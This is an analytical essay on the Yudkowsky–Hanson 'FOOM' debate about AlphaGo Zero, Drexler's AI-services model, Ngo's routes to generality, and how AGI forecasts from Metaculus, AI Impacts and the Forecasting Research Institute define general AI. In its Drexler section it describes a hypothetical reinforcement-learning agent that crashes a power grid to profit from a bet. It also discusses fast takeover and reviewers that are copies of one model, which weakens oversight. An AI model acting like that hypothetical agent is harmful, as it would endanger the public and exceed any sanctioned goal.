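DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, two months before the AlphaZero preprint. Two writers drew opposite lessons from it: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Since 2008 they had argued over whether a single AI system could one day improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM", and by "quickly" he meant weeks or hours. Hanson also expected AI to speed up economic growth, but he thought many firms and systems would share in it.

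### Yudkowsky's argument from simplicity

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasised how much the program did without. People had spent centuries working out tactics and standard opening sequences, and experts taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. It was also simpler than the original AlphaGo, with one network in place of two. His argument runs roughly as follows:

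1. If Hanson is right, skill in a domain depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components that many companies build. One laboratory with a simple program shouldn't get far ahead.
2. AlphaGo Zero was a simple program from one laboratory. It used no human Go knowledge, and it played better than the versions that did.
3. In about two years, Go programs went from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. No AI had to improve itself for this to happen.
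4. AlphaGo Zero lacked whatever makes people general. If progress will be slow and domain-specific even for systems that have this ingredient, it shouldn't have been so fast for one without it.
5. The result therefore favours the view that AI capability can rise quickly across many domains.

Yudkowsky needs the fourth premise to extend the argument from Go to general AI because, as he wrote, "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". It is also the weakest premise. Go has exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice, so progress may have been fast because the task was narrow. Yudkowsky answered that people had the same rules and still needed centuries. He suggested that anyone who wanted to keep Hanson's position now had to assume that the wider world is full of facts that are very hard to learn, that people collected them over centuries, and that an AI could not absorb them quickly. He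 asked his readers to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

His conclusion also covers many domains, but AlphaGo Zero had mastered only Go. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi provided some of the missing evidence in December.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson began by restating the question. He wanted to know whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. His argument has these steps:

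1. Computer science already has many simple, general tools that far surpass people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms are one example, and linear regression, which fits a formula to data in order to make predictions, is another.
2. All these tools together have not come close to human-level general AI.
3. People solve most problems with complex combinations of tools, and most of the difficulty lies in managing the details.
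4. AlphaGo Zero is one more tool of this kind, or is built from one.
5. It therefore says little about whether a team that finds the last missing tool could overtake everyone else.

Hanson had given a reason for the third premise a year earlier, in notes of a conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016). He describes the brain as a collection of many different modules, several of which may contribute to a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a similar view, that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

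A small calculation shows the force of this point. Suppose a task passes through n modules that each take the same time, and an invention makes one of them k times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 1/n + 1/(nk))

If k is 100, the task runs 1.98 times as fast with two modules but only 1.11 times as fast with ten. Speed is a crude measure of ability, but Hanson has this pattern in mind.

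The calculation assumes that the invention improves a single module. A better sorting algorithm would improve only sorting, but a better training algorithm might improve all ten modules, and the whole task would then run 100 times as fast. The result therefore depends heavily on whether one method can train most of the modules. Linear regression is a difficult case for Yudkowsky because it is also a single procedure that produces a different predictor for each data set, and it did not lead to general AI. On the other hand, AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler one and played better. A commenter on Hanson's reply raised this objection, which counts against the third premise, at least in Go.

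Another comment compared AlphaGo Zero's success to a large terror attack. The attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every quiet day is slight evidence that they are not, and the full record may show no trend. By the same reasoning, anyone who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view should also count against it the many domains where AI was progressing slowly in 2017. Hanson thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems, and he conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

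The dispute affects how much warning people would get. If Yudkowsky is right, one project could gain decisive power before anyone else had time to respond. In Hanson's picture, other firms would keep pace and people would see the changes coming. That doesn't mean the outcome would be safe. AI Impacts reports only that Hanson doesn't think AI would destroy much more future value than other scenarios would.

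### The network and the apparatus

One commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that "AI system" could mean the trained network or everything that produced it: "The network by itself plays one game, the apparatus learns to play games." The commenter thought AlphaGo Zero supported the idea of a tool that can learn many tasks, but only one at a time. AlphaZero soon provided better evidence for this algorithmic generality.

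The ambiguity matters most for Yudkowsky's conclusion. A better training algorithm could quickly give its owner strong specialists in many domains, provided that practice is easy to obtain and success is clearly scored in each one. AlphaGo Zero is modest evidence for that. But Yudkowsky also compares AI with the step from apes to humans, and a human is a single agent who can learn Go, medicine and carpentry. AlphaGo Zero is almost no evidence about how fast such an agent would improve, because it learned only Go.

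Hanson's comparison with sorting has the opposite weakness. It treats AlphaGo Zero as a finished tool for one job, although the training procedure can produce new tools. Because of this ability, some commenters thought algorithmic generality might be enough for general AI if a program could pick the right specialist for each task or train a new one.

### Could a coordinator turn specialists into one agent?

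One commenter pointed out that anyone with a computer can open a different program for each job, and argued that an AI that couldn't do the same shouldn't be called general. Another proposed an "algorithm switcher" that assigns each task to a suitable narrow program. A third wondered whether an AI could take over from researchers in designing and training specialized programs.

A switcher that only chooses among finished networks reaches only the second step of the scale, as does the line of code that checks the size of the board. Real jobs also tend to need several specialists in the right order. One commenter compared specialised modules to a toolbox, whose saws and hammers can build a wardrobe although none of them is made for that job. Narrow tools can achieve broad results, as the commenter meant to show, but the generality comes from the carpenter, who knows what a wardrobe is, which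 part to make first and which tool to use on it.

A coordinator that trains new specialists could do more. It would be the self-training program that the sceptic imagined in the first section, and it could reach the third step of the scale. But for each new task it would have to find out:

- whether an existing specialist can already do the task
- what counts as success, precisely enough to give a numerical reward
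- where a network could practise, and whether mistakes there would do harm
- what the network should observe and which actions it should be able to take
- when the new specialist is good enough to use

For a board game with written rules, a fairly simple program could settle most of these points. Generalised AlphaZero, for example, builds its own input format from the rules. If the request were instead to reduce waiting times at a hospital, a careless reward might favour turning patients away, and the coordinator could not safely let an untrained network practise on real appointments. It could build a simulation, but only if it already understood a lot about hospitals.

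Errors would also compound. If the coordinator gets each of the five points right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. Training also takes a lot of computation. A run as large as AlphaZero's for chess would be unreasonable for a task that comes up only once, though tolerable for a daily one.

A coordinator can therefore turn a general algorithm into a single general agent, but the coordinator must supply most of the breadth. It has to understand a huge range of tasks before it can set up training for any task it is given. The specialists it trains would make it more skilful and perhaps cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra came close to this role when it wrote models and planners for the ARC-AGI-3 games, though it wrote them as programs instead of training networks, and it started with a language model's broad knowledge.

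### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler questioned whether broad capability requires a general agent. He starts from a confusion between two senses of intelligence, much like the confusion about networks and apparatus. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Learning and performance go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a product that may never learn again.

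Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He argues that a collection of services could have this ability even if none of them were a general agent. One service might translate, another might design aircraft, and others would develop, test and improve new services at people's request. He calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, and means "comprehensive" to cover everything that "general" covers in "artificial general intelligence".

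Drexler also proposes a way for the coordinator to match tasks to services. A neural network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, and developers train these lists jointly so that a task lies close to the services that do it well. The system then looks up the nearest ones. This can work at scale, since an algorithm he cites can find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million entries within milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a system that trains a new one, which he describes as a "broad but high-latency tile" because its first use takes data, computing power and time. A further layer behind that system does AI research, which is slower and takes more resources.

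The lookup works well for finding a specialist but is less helpful when the task is unclear, because it needs a good description of the task. Drexler leaves that description to other services, which interpret requests, ask for clarification and predict what people would approve of. He accepts that these services would need very broad knowledge, but uses translation to argue that a system can have a great deal of knowledge about the world and still do only one bounded job.

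If Drexler is right, the danger from a single self-improving agent is easier to avoid, because people could get the same benefits without building one. Services can have limited goals and deadlines, developers can test them before release, and some services can criticise others. But Drexler lists many remaining risks. Services could help malicious people, make harmful products more addictive or help someone build a dangerous agent, and a group of connected services might start to behave like such an agent. He imagines a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the goal of moving money into certain accounts. The system might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid. Nobody would need such an agent in his model, but some owners might still want one.

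### Ngo's two routes

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasted two approaches to building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that still needs an appliance designed for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and then handles quite different ones with little or no further training. His example was GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word, which achieved leading results on several other language tests.

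Ngo treated the two routes as the ends of a spectrum. Even AlphaZero generalised slightly, since it trained against itself and then faced opponents with other styles. He expected the task-based route to make a lot of progress wherever data is plentiful, and predicted it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the other route did.

Ngo's main argument for generalisation concerned jobs such as running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the industry, the competitors, the government and how all of them may change over decades. Nobody can simulate all that accurately enough for billions of training steps, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from. People manage because they reuse skills they learned elsewhere. Ngo therefore expected AIs that generalise to do such jobs well before anyone could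 train a specialist for them. Such jobs are also a serious problem for a training coordinator, which would need somewhere for its new specialist to practise.

This route leads to different risks. Developers who train a system for one task know what it is for, but a system that generalises can acquire abilities that nobody chose or thought to test. Ngo also noted that running a trained AI costs far less than training it, so he expected the first very capable systems to work as large groups of copies, which could divide up problems and share discoveries. They might also improve the training of their successors, though he thought the computing power needed for retraining would limit this somewhat, even when new ideas came quickly. He left as a separate question whether the copies would want to cooperate, and towards what goals.

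### How the predictions have fared

The original debate ran to about 700 pages. A reviewer searched it for predictions that events had since tested, and scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023):

| Prediction | Made by | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is a promising route to AI | Hanson | Wrong |
| AI will probably arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky | Looks right so far |
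| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
| Improvements to one AI project will mostly not help others | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Wrong |
| Human knowledge matters little if the architecture is right | Yudkowsky | Unclear |

The reviewer gave Hanson a slight lead overall, but several commenters disagreed. One thought the spread of very general architectures clearly favoured Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power and large investments clearly favoured Hanson.

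Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008. Nobody has refuted this, since such a program might exist but remain undiscovered. But his expectation that progress would come mainly from better algorithms was specific enough that it could be proved wrong. In the comments, the reviewer estimated that from 2012 to 2020, computing power per training run grew more than 10,000 times, while algorithmic efficiency improved 44 times. Other commenters disputed the second figure, and some thought that researchers' time had been the real bottleneck.

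The verdict on sharing looks less certain when we consider training methods and trained parameters separately. A better transformer design helps with speech, images and text, so Hanson was right that improvements would spread between projects. Exchanging what two networks have learned is harder. One commenter called it nearly impossible for language models and said developers mostly train new models from scratch. Others replied that averaging two models' parameters can work if the models had the same starting point and early training.

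The exchange about AlphaGo Zero was mainly about human knowledge, and on that question the evidence from the broadest systems is mixed. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and even DeepMind's StarCraft II agent needed human games to get started. In this respect, AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to how AI systems would become broad. But the assumption that Yudkowsky had asked people to write down also included the claim that an AI could not absorb such knowledge quickly, which has proved false, since a single network can take in centuries of writing in one training run.

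A commenter who leaned towards Hanson in 2017 said a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change his mind. Much of that has happened, judging by the systems' design. The reviewer considers GPT-3, which is mostly one large transformer, probably simpler than AlphaGo. Hanson could reply that the complexity has moved into billions of trained parameters, full of human content. The debate had not specified whether to measure the complexity of the training algorithm, which stayed fairly simple, or that of the trained network, which became enormously complicated.

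Yudkowsky later claimed that he had argued in the debate for simple architectures that generalise widely. The reviewer searched the text and found no clear statement of this. Yudkowsky did write that human-like performance in a field such as biology research would need a mind that could also learn many other jobs. That prediction is about the range of jobs a mind could learn, and leaves open how simple its design would be.

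Drexler made a claim that was easier to test. He questioned why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, and thought that components with a clear focus would give better results. He was writing about end-to-end reinforcement learning, and there he may still be right, since ScaleZero struggled to train one network on 26 Atari games. But his claim failed as a forecast of where broad ability would come from, because pretrained networks write, translate, program and explain with the same parameters.

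Drexler was more positive in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 Years* (2023). He judged that his abstract model fitted current AI "quite well", although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. There is some support for this, since companies sell AI as services, connect it to search engines and other tools, and keep training separate from use. But his model is so flexible that it is hard to think of a successful design that would have contradicted it. His 2019 report counts the experts inside a single neural network as fine-grained services, and by that definition a giant network is also a collection of services.

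Ngo's account of breadth fits the evidence best, though he had the advantage of writing after GPT-3. His view also needs some correction, because developers still train general models on particular kinds of task. For example, Gemini succeeded in very few of SIMA 2's game tasks before it trained on gameplay. Ngo's forecast about chief executives is specific enough to be proved wrong, but it has not yet been resolved.

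Companies now use these models in a way that combines Drexler's picture with Ngo's, and this weakens one of Drexler's safeguards. He expected different services to check one another, with critics examining proposals and rival teams looking for flaws. Today the service that proposes a plan and the service that reviews it may be two copies of one network with different instructions. Such copies have the same parameters, so they are likely to miss many of the same flaws.

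## What forecasts of general AI count as general

Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler and Ngo argued about how general AI would arrive but mostly did not say when. Several surveys and forecasting sites give dates, and their most recent forecasts range from 2027 to 2098. The questions behind these forecasts differ in what they count as general. Some require one system that can do everything on a list, while others would accept a large collection of separate machines.

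Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions on general AI, and the figures below are its medians for October 2026. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest survey, which came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events.

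| Question | Central date | Middle half of the forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | None |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | Not given | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | Not given | None |
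| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that general AI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | Not given | The same |

### Metaculus: one unified system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the older of the two Metaculus questions. The full criteria appear under its original title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. They call for "a single unified software system" with four abilities, all within easy reach of a typical college-educated person:

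- It passes a Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and have to tell the program from a person.
- It scores at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
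- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 20 billion frames of training, about 900 times the 21.6 million frames in a hundred hours of play.

A further clause says that a "unified" system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it plays. It may not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". This rules out simply putting a chess network and a Go network into one file, so the question requires a substantial version of the second step of the scale.

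The clause leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a language model hands Montezuma's Revenge to a separate game-playing network, reads that network's log and describes the progress in words. The system passes the practical test, but it still contains a part that can do only one task. If people disagreed about such a system, the question's author and two experts of his choice would vote. A credible statement by the developers can also settle the question without a public demonstration.

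The second Metaculus question has the same clause but harder tasks. Its criteria are reproduced in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It also has to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, answer questions in many academic subjects, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

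For the academic questions, Manifold's text requires 90 per cent on average and at least 75 per cent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves Metaculus's own wording from March 2026, includes only the average requirement. The minimum matters for generality because, without it, a system that scored 92 per cent in 56 of the test's 57 subjects and 0 in the last would still meet the requirement, with an average of 90.4 per cent.

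Neither question explicitly requires held-out tasks, and developers can train on public exams and programming problems. The long Turing test comes closest to the third step, because judges may raise any subject, including ones the developers never considered. The Montezuma's Revenge task tests how quickly a system learns, but the wording doesn't make clear whether developers may start a new training run for it.

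### AI Impacts: any number of machines

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the exact wording of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" excludes human help, but "machines" is plural, and the one that drives a lorry need not be the one that translates a contract. The difference from Metaculus comes down to word order:

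- **AI Impacts:** for every task e, there is a machine θ_e that can do it.
- **Metaculus:** there is one system θ that can do every task e on the list.

For the same set of tasks, a system that satisfies the second statement also satisfies the first, but not vice versa. AI Impacts is much stricter about breadth, though, because its question covers every task that people do, including physical work. The only exceptions are cases such as jury service, where being human is itself the advantage.

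The same survey has a separate question about the full automation of labour, which is reached once "machines could be built" to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The machines need not exist yet. Of all the definitions in the forecasts, this is the closest to algorithmic generality, because a training procedure that could produce a specialist for any occupation would be enough, even if nobody had run it.

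The survey's questions about 39 individual milestones are looser still. A milestone counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year of deciding to. One of the 39 is beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. A purpose-built system would count, so forecasts for these milestones are not forecasts about general systems.

### The Forecasting Research Institute: what a panel would accept

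The Forecasting Research Institute defines general AI as "a commercially available AI system" that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The word "system" is singular, so the definition appears to require single-agent generality over office work. But the definition has no clause like Metaculus's that rules out combining specialists, so a company could sell a thousand networks under one name, with a program to choose between them, and call the product a system.

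The panel would have to decide whether to accept that. Its members forecast whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and if so, when. The forecast is therefore about opinion as well as technology, and the panel might recognise a system as general AI years after its release. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, in which the Forecasting Research Institute presents the panel, the institute first presented forecasts of this kind as plain probabilities and later corrected its account.

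The median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. The unconditional chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057 or 2058. This calculation is only approximate because it treats the experts' median answers as if one person had given them all.

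### Where AlphaZero stands in two definitions

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) also proposed a scale, which rates performance and generality separately. Its performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

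"Levels of AGI" (2023) classifies AlphaZero, along with Stockfish, as superhuman narrow AI, the highest level of performance. It classifies ChatGPT, a far weaker chess player, as emerging general AI. AlphaZero used a separate network for each of its three board games, but it would still be narrow on this scale if one network played all three, because they are a small, clearly defined set of tasks. Five years earlier, Hassabis had called AlphaZero a stepping stone to general AI. The two descriptions are compatible, since work on a narrow system can help researchers build a general one, but the 2023 classification is much clearer about what AlphaZero itself could do.

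*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing, speed and storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little under 60 per cent overall, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

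AlphaZero would score close to zero because it cannot read a question. The memory requirement also affects much broader systems. A network with fixed parameters and no lasting memory can use what it learned in training, but not what it learned in earlier sessions.

### A thousand specialists

An invented example shows how the definitions come apart. Suppose that everything people are paid to do consists of a thousand tasks, which also cover the abilities on both Metaculus lists. Machines do all of them better and more cheaply than people, under one of three arrangements:

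- **The collection** consists of a thousand networks, each trained separately for one task.
- **The workshop** has the same thousand networks and an automated system that trains a new one on request.
- **The single agent** is one network that does all thousand tasks with the same parameters.

| Definition | Collection | Workshop | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, both questions | No | Doubtful | Yes, if it can describe its own work |
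| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Only if the panel accepts it as one system | Only if the panel accepts it as one system | Yes, if it is on sale |
| Morris and colleagues | No, it is a thousand narrow systems | Arguably, since it acquires new skills | Yes for breadth, but it may not learn new skills |
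| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Depends on what the training system itself can do | Not without lasting memory |

Only the two AI Impacts definitions clearly accept all three arrangements. Taken literally, they also make the collection and the workshop hard to tell apart. AI research is a paid occupation, so a collection that covers every occupation includes a network that can train other networks. Managing a business is another, so the collection also includes a network that can assign jobs to the others. Together, these specialists could organise themselves into something that behaves much like one agent.

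The arrangements differ more before that point. Suppose instead that people do 20,000 kinds of task, and that the thousand networks or the single agent can do only 1,000 of them. The single agent can still satisfy the Metaculus questions if its 1,000 tasks include the abilities those questions list. It doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, because people still have to do the other 19,000 tasks.

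The collection also fails that definition. But if the procedure that trained the first thousand networks would also work for the rest, machines "could be built" for every occupation, and labour counts as fully automatable. The workshop could then train those machines and replace most human work without becoming a unified system in Metaculus's sense.

How much work it replaces depends on the cost and delay of adding a task. Let training a specialist cost F, and let one job cost w when a person does it and c when the specialist does. Over n jobs, the specialist is cheaper if

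F + nc < nw, or n > F ÷ (w − c)

If training costs $50,000 and takes ten days, a person charges $100 per job, and the specialist costs $1 per job to run, then the specialist becomes cheaper after about 505 jobs (50,000 ÷ 99). That takes less than three weeks for a task that comes up 10,000 times a year, but more than 50 years for one that comes up ten times a year. A ten-day wait would hardly matter for a monthly payroll, but it would make the workshop useless in an emergency for which it had not already trained a specialist.

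If training instead cost $50 and took one minute, the specialist would be cheaper from the first job, and a customer would struggle to tell the workshop from a single agent that can handle unfamiliar tasks. At the other extreme, AlphaZero took 45,000 TPU-hours to train for chess alone.

The forecast questions mostly leave this cost out. The Forecasting Research Institute limits only the cost of running a system, so the $1 specialist passes easily, however expensive it was to train. It is unclear whether AI Impacts' phrase "more cheaply than human workers" includes the cost of training. If it does, people could keep doing rare tasks long after machines can do them.

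Adding a task to the single agent also takes work. An agent that generalises may need only a description of the task, but one that is competent only at the tasks it was trained on needs further training, which may damage its other skills, as happened to UniZero in Seaquest.

### Why the dates don't follow the definitions

Definitions alone don't determine the dates in AI Impacts' results. Automating every occupation should be no harder than having machines that can do every task, so its date should be no later, yet the first has a date of 2098 and the second 2042. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and is still 56.

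Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They point out that participants who answered about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers first, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Such examples may make full automation seem more remote. Only the participants who answered about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

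The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey told participants to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions, so this requirement would explain the later date only if some participants considered adoption anyway. In that case, the later date reflects how they read the question rather than its definition.

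Even the format of the question has a large effect. In 2023, AI Impacts gave some participants fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, and gave others fixed years and asked for the probability. Both groups saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked participants what fraction of the way to human level their own field had progressed during their career. Projecting those answers forward gave a median of 19 years.

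Dates also change when the question stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved to 2042 and then to January 2026. That month passed without a qualifying system, and the recent medians have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
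|---|---|---|
| October 2025, from Anthony's question page | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026, from Metaculus | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026, from Metaculus | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between June and October 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for the first general system moved more than two years earlier. AI Impacts' figure of 2042 rests on answers that were 21 months old when it was published. The gap between that figure and Metaculus's latest medians therefore reflects nearly two years of news about AI as well as a difference in definition.

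The forecasters differ too. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent responded. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part. Manifold's market copies the criteria of Metaculus's second question, but its expected date is in 2036, about six years after Metaculus's median. Part of that gap arises because Manifold reports an average, and a few very late dates can push an average later.

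AI Impacts combines its answers in another way. It fits a curve to each participant's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three people put the chance by 2040 at 90, 45 and 30 per cent. The average is 55 per cent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent before 2040. The median of their individual dates would fall after 2040, because two of the three give less than a 50 per cent chance by then.

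Some of the earliest forecasts in recent surveys come from a poll whose definition of general AI is among the closest to the third step. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the poll, which the publication Cybernews conducted among 103 researchers in October 2026. The definition includes tasks different from those the system was originally trained for. Even so, 22.3 per cent of respondents thought such AI already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the poll specified no test, so each respondent could decide how different a task had to be.

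A harder definition alone can't explain the 20-year gap between Metaculus's forecast for the first general system and the forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, because each definition has a requirement the other lacks. Metaculus requires robotic assembly, while the institute requires expert performance in every office occupation at a limited cost. Measuring the effect of the definition would require asking similar people, at the same time and in the same format, about one unified system and about a collection of systems that does the same tasks.

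### Two mistakes in using these forecasts

If a laboratory announced that one algorithm had mastered a thousand games in a thousand separate runs, that should change very little in our estimate of how close Metaculus's unified system is. Such a result is likely whether or not anyone is close to building that system.

For example, suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that a unified system will arrive within five years. The reader would expect the thousand runs to succeed with probability 0.9 if such a system is near, and 0.8 if it isn't. The updated chance is then

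(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

If a single network had learned all thousand games without losing any skills, the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, and the same calculation would give 0.86. These invented numbers illustrate why the number of training runs matters less than whether the tasks share parameters.

The separate runs still have some relevance to forecasts of general AI. Specialists can produce training examples for a broader network, as they did for Gato, and a good algorithm might later train one network on many games. The runs are also direct evidence on AI Impacts' question about occupations, to the extent that the occupations, like the games, have clear scores and allow unlimited practice.

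But the absence of a unified agent does not prove that wide automation or serious danger is far off. In the example above, the workshop could take over most paid work while both Metaculus questions remained unresolved. Anyone worried about jobs would learn more from how quickly the cost and delay of adding a task are falling, and from how many occupations allow safe practice with a reliable score.

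Many dangers require even less breadth. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 77 per cent saw it in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent were similarly concerned about several other scenarios, including dangerous groups using AI to obtain tools such as engineered viruses. A specialised system could contribute to any of these. A smaller share, 46 per cent, worried about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the scenario that depends most on a capable general agent.

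A unified agent would still add the risks that Drexler and Ngo described. But a government that waited for one before preparing for engineered viruses or mass deception could be too late.
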